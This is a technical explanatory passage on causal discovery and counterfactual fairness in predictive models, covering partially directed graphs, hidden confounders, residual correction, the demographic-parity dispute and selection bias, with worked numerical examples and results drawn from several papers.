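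- A ← B → C. The area affects both religion and income.

Each theory implies that religion and income are associated overall, but independent among people who live equally far out. Suppose the equations are linear, with correlations of 0.6 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C. Then all three theories imply a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between A and C, which falls to zero once B is held fixed. Graphs with different arrows that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests can't distinguish them.

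Whether a predictor based on income is counterfactually fair depends on which of these graphs is correct. It is unfair if A → B → C, because both other variables then descend from religion, but fair under the other two graphs, where neither variable does.

The arrangement A → B ← C leaves a different trace. B is now a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet. Religion and income both affect where people live, but have nothing to do with each other, so their correlation is zero. Among people who live equally far out, however, it is negative. If someone lives a long way out and their income doesn't explain it, religion becomes a likelier explanation. With the same correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation between A and C for a fixed B is

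$$\frac{0 - 0.6 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.6^2)(1 - 0.5^2)}} \approx -0.43.$$

Holding the middle variable fixed removes an association in a chain but creates one in a collider, where both arrows point into the middle variable. An algorithm that finds the collider pattern can therefore infer the direction of both arrows. A lender would then know that distance from the centre is a causal descendant of religion and that income isn't.

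This reasoning assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only because of how the arrows are arranged, not because effects cancel out. The assumption fails at the college that admitted 32 percent of each sex. Sex affected admission there along two paths, but the two effects cancelled out, so a test of sex against admission would find no association.

### Partially directed graphs

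According to *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Judea Pearl's general rule is that two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. The rule counts only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected, because a direct connection would hide the pattern.

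A single partially directed graph, called a CPDAG, can therefore represent a whole class of equivalent graphs. It has an arrow wherever the direction is the same in every graph in the class, and a plain line wherever the direction differs. The three theories about religion become A − B − C, while the collider stays as A → B ← C.

One collider can settle the direction of other arrows in the graph. Suppose a fourth variable, D, is connected only to B. If the arrow ran from D to B, then A and D would also form a collider at B, and the tests would have found it. So the arrow must run from B to D. In general, if an arrow runs from X to Y, and Z is connected to Y but not to X, then the arrow between Y and Z must run from Y to Z.

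Background knowledge can turn more lines into arrows. For example, income can't change age, so a line between them must point from age to income. Fixing that arrow may settle the direction of others by the same rule. But few people could draw the whole graph by hand. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* gives the number of possible graphs on ten variables as 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

All this assumes perfect tests. Tests on real data are sometimes wrong, and a graph with many variables requires many tests. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, warns that the errors can accumulate until the fairness guarantee is unreliable. Chikahara proposes sorting the variables into clusters, such as physical test scores, medical results and education, and learning only the arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer tests.

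### Definite and possible descendants

A Level 1 predictor, which uses only non-descendants of A, doesn't need every arrow. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort the variables into three kinds according to the partially directed graph:

- A definite descendant of A descends from it in every graph of the class.
- A definite non-descendant descends from it in none of them.
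- A possible descendant descends from it in some graphs but not in others.

In A − B − C, B and C are both possible descendants of A. In A → B ← C, B is definitely a descendant of A and C is definitely not.

A variable can be a definite descendant of A even when we don't know the direction of any arrow at A. Suppose lines join A to B and A to C, B and C are not connected, and the tests have established B → D ← C. The arrows at A can't both point inwards, because that would make A a collider, so at least one must point outwards. Since B and C both lead to D, D must descend from A, although B and C are each only possible descendants. Zuo and colleagues generalise this into a test that classifies every variable without listing all the graphs.

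They then compared a strict predictor, which uses only definite non-descendants, with a relaxed one that also uses possible descendants. These are the averages over 100 random graphs, each with ten variables and twenty arrows. Unfairness is the average change in a prediction when A changes, and error is the root mean squared error.

| Inputs to the predictor | Unfairness | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, including A | 0.288 | 0.621 |
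| All variables except A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| All true non-descendants | 0 | 1.065 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0 | 1.137 |

The last two rows differ only because the strict predictor cannot use some variables that were in fact safe. Losing those variables reduces accuracy much less than giving up the descendants of A does.

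Zuo and colleagues produced these figures using a partially directed graph derived from the true graph. When an algorithm learned the graph from the simulated records instead, the strict predictor's unfairness rose from 0 to 0.079, only slightly lower than the relaxed predictor's 0.084. The strict predictor is guaranteed to be fair only if the learned graph is correct.

### If nothing causes the protected attribute

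Zuo and colleagues' most useful result is that if nothing in the graph causes A, every other variable is either a definite descendant of A or a definite non-descendant, even if many lines elsewhere in the graph have no direction.

To see why, suppose some variable descends from A in one graph of the class, and take the shortest path of arrows leading to it, A → V₁ → V₂ and so on. The arrow A → V₁ is the same in every graph, because nothing points into A. A can't be connected to V₂ directly, or there would be a shorter path. So V₁ → V₂ must also be the same in every graph, since reversing it would create a new collider at V₁. The same argument fixes each later arrow. The variable therefore descends from A in every graph of the class.

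A designer who accepts the premise can then use the data to find the descendants of the protected attribute. Zuo and colleagues tried this on the records of 395 mathematics students, with sex as the protected attribute. The algorithm found four descendants of sex: drinking on weekdays, drinking at weekends, going out with friends, and time spent studying. A predictor of grades that left these out had an error of 3.509, compared with 3.490 for a predictor that used every variable. The predictor without the descendants had zero measured unfairness, but this was guaranteed because they simulated the counterfactual students from a graph in the learned class.

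The premise that no other variable causes the protected attribute is plausible for sex at birth, but less so for many other attributes. For these, Zuo and colleagues follow what Kusner and colleagues said about the mother's race, that a cause of a protected attribute should itself be protected. If religion is protected and place of origin affects religion, then place of origin also belongs in A, the set of protected attributes, and A then has no causes outside it.

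This works well for place of origin, which many people would want to protect anyway, but badly for disability. Age, occupation and past income can all contribute to a disability, so a lender following the rule would have to protect all three and couldn't use them or anything they affect. Marital status depends on age and sex, and probably on income. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* places marital status after age, race and sex in the causal order when it analyses census records, so an auditor who accepted that order and wanted to protect marital status couldn't assume that nothing causes it. Religion also has causes besides place of origin. People convert when they marry, and may become more or less observant when they move.

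The harm from wrongly assuming that A has no causes depends on the kind of predictor. For A − B − C, the assumption selects A → B → C, in which B and C both descend from A. The shortest-path argument shows that any true descendant of A remains a descendant under the assumption, as long as the learned class is right. A Level 1 predictor will therefore exclude more variables than it needs to, which makes it less accurate but not less fair. A predictor that uses residual correction may become unfair, because it may subtract an effect that doesn't exist.

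Data can sometimes reveal the direction of causal arrows. If smoking and dangerous work are unrelated in general but associated among people with equally severe disabilities, then disability is a collider, and an algorithm will draw arrows from both into disability.

### Predictors that keep the descendants

Excluding every descendant of the protected attribute A can leave no features to predict with. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in data on 32,581 borrowers, with age as the protected attribute. In the paper's graph, every other feature descended from age.

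They solve this by letting the predictor use every variable but penalising it in training for any average effect of A on its predictions. The penalty aims for a weaker requirement than counterfactual fairness, that A have no total effect on average. They prove that the partially directed graph determines this effect if and only if no undirected line touches A. If a line does touch A, the variable at the other end could be a cause of A, which the estimate should adjust for, or an effect of A, which it shouldn't.

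Li and colleagues handle such undirected lines by considering every possible set of direct causes of A. Two variables joined to A by undirected lines can both be its direct causes only if they are also connected to each other, since otherwise they would form a new collider at A. In the example with B → D ← C, this leaves three options: A has no causes, B causes it, or C causes it. The method estimates the effect of A under each option and trains the predictor to reduce the largest estimate. Chikahara applies a similar worst-case rule to clusters.

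Zuo and colleagues say that their 2024 method doesn't extend to counterfactual fairness, because identifying counterfactuals in partially directed graphs is an open problem. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

An error in a learned graph can misclassify variables as descendants or non-descendants of the protected attribute, even if the error doesn't involve that attribute directly. In one seven-variable example, an algorithm does this by reversing the arrow between two ordinary features, B and C. Changing A → G → L to A → G ← L, where G is grades and L is test scores, had the same effect. Unlike the ambiguity in A − B − C, this kind of error becomes less likely with more data, because the two graphs imply different independences.

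#### Identifiability and bounds

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Su and colleagues want to identify the probability that a given prediction would have been made if A had been different, for people with a certain value of A and certain other known features. They call these other features the context. The question concerns individuals if the context includes everything on record, as in the original definition of counterfactual fairness, and a subgroup if it includes less.

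According to Su and colleagues, the probability is identifiable if the context contains no definite or possible descendants of A. Otherwise, they calculate bounds. Each possible descendant in the context either descends from A or doesn't, so m of them give up to 2ᵐ cases. The bounds are the highest and lowest probabilities across these cases.

Su and colleagues' identifiability condition is too weak, because it lets the predictor use descendants of A that are not in the context. An empty context, for example, satisfies the condition automatically. With that context and a score equal to income in the disability example, people with A = 1 have an average score of −0.6. Setting A to 0 would change their average to 0 if disability affects income, but leave it at −0.6 if income affects disability. Su and colleagues' formula gives −0.6 in both cases, because it keeps the other features at their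 actual values. The condition is sufficient if none of the predictor's inputs outside the context descend from A in any graph of the class.

They tested the bounds on simulated data with 20 variables, 40 arrows and two yes-or-no features as the context, which gives four subgroups:

| Subgroup | Lower bound | True unfairness | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.446 |
| 2 | −0.098 | −0.055 | 0.188 |
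| 3 | −0.023 | 0.211 | 0.232 |
| 4 | −0.102 | 0.146 | 0.197 |

All four pairs of bounds contain the true value, but three also contain zero. An auditor with only the bounds therefore couldn't tell whether there is any unfairness in those three subgroups or, if there is, whether it favours A = 1 or A = 0.

#### Results on real data

To build a fairer predictor, Su and colleagues first train an ordinary one on all the variables. They then change its predictions, with some randomness, as little as they can while keeping the worst-case unfairness within a chosen limit, usually 0.05.

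The method was tested on three datasets. Adult contains 48,842 census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. ACSPublicCoverage contains 205,458 records, used to predict who has public health insurance. COMPAS contains the records of 6,172 criminal defendants, used to predict who will reoffend. The protected attribute is race in COMPAS and sex in the other two. Each table cell gives accuracy, then unfairness.

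| Predictor | Adult | COMPAS | ACSPublicCoverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.787, 0.193 | 0.683, 0.232 | 0.784, 0.247 |
| All variables except A | 0.780, 0.153 | 0.680, 0.226 | 0.782, 0.229 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0.704, 0.097 | 0.631, 0.188 | 0.719, 0.077 |
| Su and colleagues' method | 0.753, 0.043 | 0.652, 0.048 | 0.748, 0.037 |
| Non-descendants in the "true" graph | 0.685, 0 | 0.614, 0 | 0.694, 0 |

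On COMPAS, the method cuts unfairness from 0.232 to 0.048, while accuracy falls only from 0.683 to 0.652. Removing race from the inputs barely reduces unfairness.

These figures depend on which causal graph is treated as true. Nobody knows the true graph for real defendants, so Su and colleagues used an algorithm to learn a partially directed graph from the data, drew one graph at random from the class it represents, and simulated counterfactuals as if that graph were true. The experiment therefore tests how well the method works when the correct graph in the class is unknown. Because it can't test whether the class contains the real causal graph, it doesn't establish that the predictor would be fair to actual defendants.

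The third row of the table is also puzzling. A definite non-descendant of race doesn't descend from it in any graph of the class, including the one used as the truth, so the unfairness in that row should be zero. The predictor in that row is also more accurate than the one in the last row, which should have had at least as many inputs. Perhaps the third-row predictor used features that did descend from race in the "true" graph.

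Before drawing that graph, Su and colleagues deleted any arrows that the algorithm had pointed into sex or race, reasoning that no other feature could affect them. That assumption is reasonable, but deleting an arrow can hide an association that the algorithm found. If the algorithm draws an arrow from occupation to sex, reversing it would make occupation a descendant of sex, whereas deleting it may leave the two unconnected. Occupation would then count as safe to use.

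### Auditing one predictor under many graphs

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* uses discovery algorithms to audit existing predictors rather than to build new ones. It accounts for both the lines that no test can orient and the errors that tests make on limited data. It learns a partially directed graph from each resampled version of the dataset, lists every graph in the class, and uses each one to calculate what the predictor would have decided for each person had A been different.

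One measure of disagreement concerns the arrows. If a share p of all the graphs contains a particular arrow, that arrow's entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

H is 0 if the graphs all agree about an arrow and 1 if exactly half of them contain it. The paper averages H over all the arrows that appear in any graph, and then over only the arrows among A and its descendants. Since p is a share of graphs, a sample that leaves many lines undirected counts for more than one that leaves few. The other measure, which concerns the verdict, is the range across graphs of the shares of positive and negative predictions that flip when A changes.

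On simulated data, the result depended heavily on the causal restrictions the experimenters imposed. With no restrictions, changing A from 0 to 1 flipped an average of 20.5 percent of a logistic regression's negative predictions, with a 95 percent interval of 0 to 60 percent. When they required A to come before the two features, the average was 57.9 percent and the interval was 50 to 66.7 percent. When they instead forbade an arrow from A to the first feature, the average was 0.4 percent and the interval was 0 to 6.7 percent. The last two intervals are both fairly narrow, but they contradict each other. A narrow interval means that the graphs satisfying the restriction agree, even if the restriction is false.

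For COMPAS, the experimenters kept only Black and white defendants and drew 100 samples. Without guidance, the samples produced 57 different partially directed graphs and 1,061 graphs in total. Requiring race, age and sex to come before all other variables, with no arrows among the three, reduced these numbers to 29 and 352. Average entropy fell from 0.588 to 0.262, but rose from 0.259 to 0.329 among race and its descendants.

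None of the classifiers had race as an input, but changing it still flipped many of their predictions. These are the averages with the required order, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | "Won't reoffend" predictions that flip if a white defendant had been Black | "Will reoffend" predictions that flip if a Black defendant had been white |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5–29.1) | 39.1% (37.4–41.7) |
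| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8–28.8) | 28.2% (28.2–28.2) |
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7–42.3) | 37.2% (36.7–37.3) |

The intervals are this narrow partly because the experimenters fitted linear equations to every graph and let nothing cause race. Under those two conditions, Markov equivalent graphs all give the same counterfactuals, just as reversing the arrow between grades and test scores was harmless. The interval can then widen only because different samples lead to different connections, colliders or fitted equations.

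The audit of Adult used 10 samples, with sex as the protected attribute. Without guidance, it suggested that the classifiers didn't discriminate, but with great uncertainty. When the experimenters required age, native country, race and sex to come first, it found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. The graphs nevertheless varied more, with average entropy rising from 0.496 to 0.666. The required order had ruled out arrows into sex and the other early variables, including some that the algorithm had found with high confidence, and the remaining arrows were less certain. The required order therefore decided the fairness verdict, and made it more certain even though the graph became less certain.

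### Direction from the shape of the errors

Independence tests use only some of the information in the data. If we assume an additive noise model, in which each variable equals a function of its causes plus an independent error term, the errors can reveal the direction of causation, even with only two variables.

As a simple example, let two coin flips set A and U to −1 or 1, and let X = A + U. If A affects X, the error is X − A, which is just U and is independent of A. Now try the opposite arrow. The best linear prediction of A from X is X/2, and this leaves the following errors:

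| X | A | Error, A − X/2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The errors are uncorrelated with X but not independent of it, because they are zero at the extremes of X's range and large in the middle. So the data don't fit a linear model in which X affects A and the error is independent of X. If one of the two linear models is right, the arrow runs from A to X.

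The method fails if all relationships are linear and all variables are normally distributed, because uncorrelated normal errors are also independent, so both directions fit the assumption. The disability and income example was of this kind. Otherwise, only one direction usually fits. If the function is curved, it can be possible to tell the directions apart even with normal errors.

Protected attributes are often recorded as yes or no, which creates a problem for additive noise models. Suppose disability is coded as 0 or 1 and low income really does cause it. An additive noise model of this arrow sets disability equal to a function of income plus an error independent of income, and the sum must be 0 or 1 at every income. If the error takes two values, this is possible only if the function is the same at every income, which means income has no effect. If the error takes only one value, income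 determines disability exactly. In all other cases, the model can't fit the true arrow, so it will fit either the opposite arrow or neither.

The scale on which a variable is measured matters too. If income equals a function of disability plus an independent error, the logarithm of income generally does not have that form. Su and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all count linearity and additive noise among the strong assumptions needed to recover a single graph. Chikahara adds that if such an assumption is false, the fairness guarantee can fail.

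### The assumption that nothing is hidden

All of these methods assume that there are no hidden confounders. Both papers by Zuo and colleagues state the assumption, as do Chikahara and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. Li and colleagues and Su and colleagues rely on it implicitly, because the partially directed graphs they use cannot represent a hidden common cause. The standard noise-based methods also need it, because a hidden common cause of A and X generally makes the errors depend on the supposed cause, whichever direction is tested. Zuo and colleagues say they make the assumption because discovery algorithms don't work well without it. Some algorithms allow for hidden confounders, but they leave more of the graph undecided.

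Without the assumption that no common causes are hidden, even a collider doesn't establish that one variable affects another. Suppose again that religion and income are independent overall, but associated among people who live equally far from the city centre. An algorithm that makes the assumption will draw an arrow from religion to distance. But religion may have no effect on where people live, and both may depend on the family they grew up in, which isn't recorded. If other unrecorded factors link distance to income in the same way, the pattern of independences is identical. The tests can then establish only that distance doesn't affect religion or income. A lender who trusted the arrow and subtracted from distance the part that religion predicts would be correcting for an effect that doesn't exist.

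## How a hidden common cause spoils the correction

Residual correction subtracts from a feature the part that the protected attribute, A, predicts. If A affects the feature and nothing else links the two, this removes exactly the effect of A. If a hidden cause also affects both, the part that A predicts differs from the effect of A, so the correction removes too much or too little.

### Correcting income for disability

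Suppose again that the severity of a disability, A, and income, X, have means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.6. This time, childhood poverty, C, both raises the severity of disability and lowers income, while disability itself has only a small effect on income:

$$A = 0.5C + e_A, \qquad X = -0.2A - 0.8C + e_X.$$

C has a variance of 1. The error terms are normal, independent of C and of each other, and have variances of 0.75 and 0.16, which keep the variances of A and X at 1.

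The lender has no record of childhood poverty and regresses income on disability alone. The slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, X)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = -0.2 + (-0.8 \times 0.5) = -0.6.$$

Only −0.2 of this is the effect of disability. The other −0.4 is a spurious association, because disabled people are more likely to have grown up poor. The lender can't separate the two, so the correction adds back the full 0.6 and gives the score X + 0.6A.

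The same applicant as before has A = 1 and X = −1. What would the score have been if A had been 0?

1. *Abduction*: the part of this applicant's income that doesn't come from disability is −0.8C + e_X = X + 0.2A = −0.8.
2. *Action*: set A to 0. This cuts the arrow from childhood poverty to disability, but the applicant still grew up in the same home.
3. *Prediction*: income is now −0.8.

| Score | Actual score | Score had A been 0 | Verdict |
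|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −0.8 | Unfair |
| X + 0.6A | −0.4 | −0.8 | Unfair |
| X + 0.2A | −0.8 | −0.8 | Fair |

Each unit of A moves the corrected score by 0.4 and uncorrected income by 0.2 in the opposite direction, so the correction has doubled the unfairness. In general, if A's effect on the feature is τ and the hidden cause adds a spurious κ to the slope, each unit of A moves the uncorrected feature by τ and the corrected one by −κ. The correction therefore helps only if κ is smaller in magnitude than τ.

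If the lender had recorded childhood poverty, regressing income on both disability and poverty would have given the right coefficient, −0.2. The lender could also have used poverty directly, as a Level 1 predictor does, because it isn't a descendant of disability. But with records of disability and income alone, the lender can't work out how the −0.6 divides into −0.2 and −0.4.

A demographic parity check gets both scores wrong here. The unfair score, X + 0.6A, passes because it is still independent of disability in the data. The fair score, X + 0.2A, fails because it has a covariance of −0.4 with A. Disabled applicants are more likely to have grown up poor, and their scores are lower on average as a result.

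### Where the hidden cause sits

The harm depends on which two variables share the hidden cause.

| Variables with a hidden common cause | Effect on the fairness of the residuals |
|---|---|
| A and a feature | The residual moves with A |
| A and the outcome | None |
| A feature and the outcome | None |
| Two features | None if the equations are linear, the model includes every arrow from an earlier variable to a later one, and A has no hidden cause in common with the features; otherwise the residual may move with A |

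Hidden causes of the outcome do no harm because the correction never uses the outcome. In the red car example, aggression, U, is a hidden cause of both car colour and accidents. The regression of X = αA + βU on A has the slope

$$\alpha + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, U)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = \alpha,$$

since A and U are independent. The residual is βU, which doesn't descend from A. A hidden cause of race and accidents wouldn't change this calculation, as long as the insurer predicted accidents from the residual alone and didn't put A back in. The hidden cause of colour and accidents is even useful, because without it the residual would say nothing about accidents.

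However, the hidden cause must not itself be a descendant of A. Ball simulated an example in which race affects the type of school people attend, which is unrecorded, and the type of school affects both their test scores and the outcome. There are two types of school, 0 and 1. A quarter of people in one group attend type 1, and three quarters in the other. If attending type 1 raises a test score by ζ, the average effect of school differs by 0.5ζ between the groups, and regressing scores on race subtracts each group's average. But changing a particular person's race changes the effect of school on their score by either ζ or nothing, depending on whether it changes their school. The residual therefore changes by at least 0.5ζ for everyone, even though the changes average out to zero.

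Ball found no unfairness when the type of school had no direct effect on the outcome. That result depends on the simulation, where the type of school raised two test scores and lowered two others by the same amount, so its effects cancelled out in their sum. If it had raised all four scores, a predictor based on their sum would have been unfair even without a direct effect on the outcome. When the hidden variable didn't depend on race, predictions became less accurate but stayed fair, as the table implies.

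#### Two features with a hidden common cause

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues represent a hidden common cause of two features as a correlation between the features' error terms. They warn that the computed residuals may then depend on the protected attribute, A. Their example uses the law school data, with an arrow from grades, G, to test scores, L.

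Whether the warning applies depends on the equations. Take a linear model in which A affects both features:

$$G = aA + e_G, \qquad L = bA + cG + e_L.$$

The errors are independent of A, but a hidden cause such as family wealth links them, so that e_L = ρe_G + e′, where e′ is unrelated to e_G. Since e_G = G − aA, substitution gives

$$L = (b - \rho a)A + (c + \rho)G + e'.$$

A regression of L on A and G gives these coefficients, and both are wrong. But the two mistakes cancel out in the residual, e′, which depends only on the error terms and is therefore fair.

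With the earlier numbers, a = −2, b = −1 and c = 0.5, and ρ = 0.6, the regression gives a coefficient of 1.1 for grades and 0.2 for A, which is the wrong sign for A's direct effect. If A rises by 1, grades and test scores both fall by 2, and the residual L − 1.1G − 0.2A changes by −2 + 2.2 − 0.2 = 0.

The cancellation works only if the regression includes a term for A. Suppose A has no direct effect on test scores, so the true graph is A → G → L and the designer omits an arrow from A to L. Then L = 0.5G + e_L, and the designer regresses L on G alone. If half the students have A = 1 and e_G has variance 1, then G has variance 2 and the slope is 0.5 + 0.6/2 = 0.8. Raising A by 1 lowers grades by 2 and test scores by 1, so the residual L − 0.8G rises by 0.6. The residual is therefore unfair, even though every arrow in the designer's graph is correct. It would have been fair if the designer had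 included the unnecessary arrow from A to L.

Including doubtful arrows is therefore a useful precaution, but it can also create unfairness. Ball simulated chains of features in which only the last one depended on A, and fitted a model with arrows from A to all of them. With more than about five features, the small errors in estimating arrows that didn't exist built up into noticeable unfairness.

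The cancellation can also fail if the equations aren't linear. Suppose half of people have A = 1, and

$$G = A + e_G, \qquad L = G^2 + e_L, \qquad e_L = 0.8e_G + e',$$

where e_G is normal with a variance of 1. The designer knows that L depends on the square of G and regresses L on G² and A. The hidden cause pushes the coefficient of G² from 1 to 1.2 and that of A from 0 to −0.2. Changing A from 0 to 1 then changes the residual by −0.4e_G. This is zero on average, but someone with e_G = 1 loses 0.4 and someone with e_G = −1 gains 0.4. The regression needed a plain G as well as G² to absorb the hidden cause. With additive errors, a regression flexible enough to fit any function of A and G would still give a fair residual. The danger comes from fitting the right causal equation and nothing more.

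### The dispute over demographic parity

In the example of disability and childhood poverty, X + 0.2A satisfies only counterfactual fairness, while X + 0.6A satisfies only demographic parity. This contradicts *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), which argued that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. If they were, nobody would need a causal model to check counterfactual fairness.

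Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity assumes that background factors are independent of A. They defend this assumption partly on moral grounds, arguing that background factors represent what people can control and that it would be troubling if someone's "worthiness" depended on race. But childhood poverty is also a background factor, and people can't control whether they grow up poor. Silva, replying in 2024, accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity only in the simplest case, where the predictor uses nothing but error terms that are independent of A.

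The other half of the proof takes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and relabels its output as the person's background factor. The lender, for example, would rename X + 0.6A as U and predict U. Since an intervention on A can't change a background factor, the renamed predictor is counterfactually fair by definition. But the applicant who scored −0.4 would still have scored −0.8 without the disability. Silva calls this mistake reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause.

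Rosenblatt and Witter say they are free to build a causal model of their choice, and they acknowledge an earlier theorem that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. They thereby give up most of the claim, because a causal model is supposed to describe how disability affects income, which isn't up to the lender.

Silva also shows that demographic parity can fail to imply counterfactual fairness even without confounding. Suppose A is 0 or 1 and scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, so a predictor equal to the score satisfies demographic parity. Each person has two potential scores, one for each value of A, and we observe only one of them. Let the correlation between them be r. If someone with A = 0 and a score of x had A = 1 instead, their score would be drawn from a normal distribution with mean rx and variance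 1 − r². The prediction stays the same only if r = 1, which residual correction assumes when it keeps each person's error fixed.

The 2022 paper's experiments are no more persuasive. Rosenblatt and Witter compared three methods based on Kusner and colleagues' Levels 1 to 3 with simpler ones, and found that two of the simpler methods were fairer, more accurate and faster. One of these two shifts and rescales each group's predictions to give all groups the same mean and spread. On confounded data, this removes the whole gap between groups, just as X + 0.6A does. Their version of Level 1 used every feature except A, which, as Silva points out, is fairness through unawareness, the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

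The claim has nevertheless spread. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports the equivalence as an established result and rejects counterfactual fairness partly because of it.

More limited equivalences do hold. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove three of them for cases where A and the outcome are associated although neither affects the other's true value:

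- If A affects only how the outcome is recorded, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. This would be the case if people of different races committed crimes at the same rate but police pursued one race more.
- If A and the outcome both affect who is in the dataset, it is equivalent to equalised odds, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome.
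- If A and the features affect who is in the dataset, it is equivalent to calibration, which requires the outcome to be equally common in every group among people with the same prediction.

All three assume that A has no hidden cause in common with the features or the outcome, so they don't cover the childhood poverty example. They also assume faithfulness, which is easier to accept for a natural process than for a predictor trained to satisfy demographic parity, because the training may make effects cancel out exactly.

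*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) assumes that one can recover a background variable V from a person's features and A, and that all remaining noise is drawn afresh in the counterfactual world. Counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity among people with the same V. This lets designers use existing statistical methods, but they still need a causal model to define V.

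### Who gets into the dataset

Even if A shares no hidden cause with any other variable in the whole population, the way people are selected into the dataset can make A associated with background factors.

Suppose A is 1 for people with a disability and 0 for everyone else. People's ability, U, is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, whether or not they have a disability. Everyone takes a test and scores X = U − A, and only people who score at least 1 apply to law school. Applicants without a disability have an ability of 1 or 2, and their average score is 1.5. Applicants with a disability all have an ability of 2 and score 1.

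In the whole population, disability lowers the average score by 1, which is its true effect. Among applicants, the gap is only 0.5, so residual correction gives the score X + 0.5A. A disabled applicant who scored 1 gets a corrected score of 1.5 but would have got 2 without the disability, so the correction makes up only half of the loss.

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) describes an applicant of this kind, whose disability halves the time available for study. Someone who still applies is probably exceptional, but the usual models treat them as an average applicant without the disability. In the numerical example, that average is 1.5. Silva objects that a counterfactually fair predictor would account for the applicant's exceptional ability. It would if it used the true causal model, where X + A gives 2. But the law school has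 records only of applicants, and a model that fits those records while treating ability as independent of disability gives the wrong answer.

Fawkes and colleagues express the problem as a failure of ignorability, the assumption that the features people would have with any given value of A are independent of the value they actually have. Random assignment guarantees this in a medical trial. Applied to sex and law school, it implies that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would have looked just like those of the women who actually applied. The assumption fails for applicants in the 1950s, because many of the men would never have gone to college if they had been born female.

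Suppose ignorability holds in the whole population, which is plausible for sex at birth. For it to hold in a dataset as well, selection must satisfy a condition. Let S = 1 mean that a person is in the dataset, and let q_a be the share of people with attribute a who are in it. S with the subscript a′ equals 1 if the person would be in the dataset had A been a′. Then for everyone with features x and attribute a, and for every other value a′,

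$$P(S_{a'} = 1 \mid x, a) = \frac{q_{a'}}{q_a}\, P(S = 1 \mid x, a).$$

A person's chance of being included in the data, relative to the average for their group, must be the same whichever group they belong to. A census or a random sample satisfies this. Otherwise, if the protected attribute A and the features both influence selection, and A also influences the features, the condition holds only if the effects happen to balance.

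Sometimes we can show that a dataset violates the condition. The Adult dataset, which both Su and colleagues and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* used, includes everyone in a census sample who works some hours, earns more than $100 a year and meets a few similar rules. Women were 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so the condition would require her probability of inclusion as a man to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. According to Fawkes and colleagues, no model with independent background factors and nothing causing sex can therefore give the right counterfactuals for Adult. A dataset that passes this test may still violate the condition.

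The calculation assumes that sex is effectively random in the general population, which the paper acknowledges is only approximately true. The paper doesn't attempt the same calculation for race, because a child's race is associated with the family's education and income from birth.

It is also unclear how counterfactual fairness applies to people who would have dropped out of the data. In the law school example, an applicant with an ability of 1 and no disability would have scored 0 with a disability and wouldn't have applied, so there is no counterfactual application for the school to treat fairly. A similar problem arises in medical trials when some patients die before the end, because nobody knows which patients would have survived under both treatments.

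Selection also matters to the dispute about demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to one of the usual models satisfies demographic parity in the data. If selection makes the model wrong, the predictor may satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. In the law school example, the truly fair score, X + A, violates demographic parity because it averages 2 for disabled applicants and 1.5 for the others.

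This problem is probably common. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) notes that being in a dataset is almost always an effect of the protected attribute. The problem can also be harder to fix than an unrecorded common cause. A lender could ask applicants about their childhoods, but a law school cannot question people who never applied.

### Berkeley again

A hidden cause of both a feature and the outcome doesn't harm residual correction, but it can mislead anyone studying only some of the paths from A. This matters for the 1973 admissions at Berkeley, which admitted about 44.2 percent of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6 percent of 4,321 female applicants. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within departments, found no significant pattern of differences, and concluded in 1975 that the admissions committees hadn't discriminated.

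Most later papers on causal fairness accept this reasoning and look only for a direct effect of sex. Comparing applicants within departments measures that effect correctly only if department choice and admission have no hidden cause in common. Another statistician, William Kruskal, raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s, using applicants' state of residence as an example. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* gives technical skills as another example, since they could affect both which department people apply to and whether they get in.

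In that case department is a collider, because sex and skill both influence it. Even if men and women are equally skilled overall, they may differ in skill within each department. Here is an invented example with 100 men and 100 women, half of each highly skilled:

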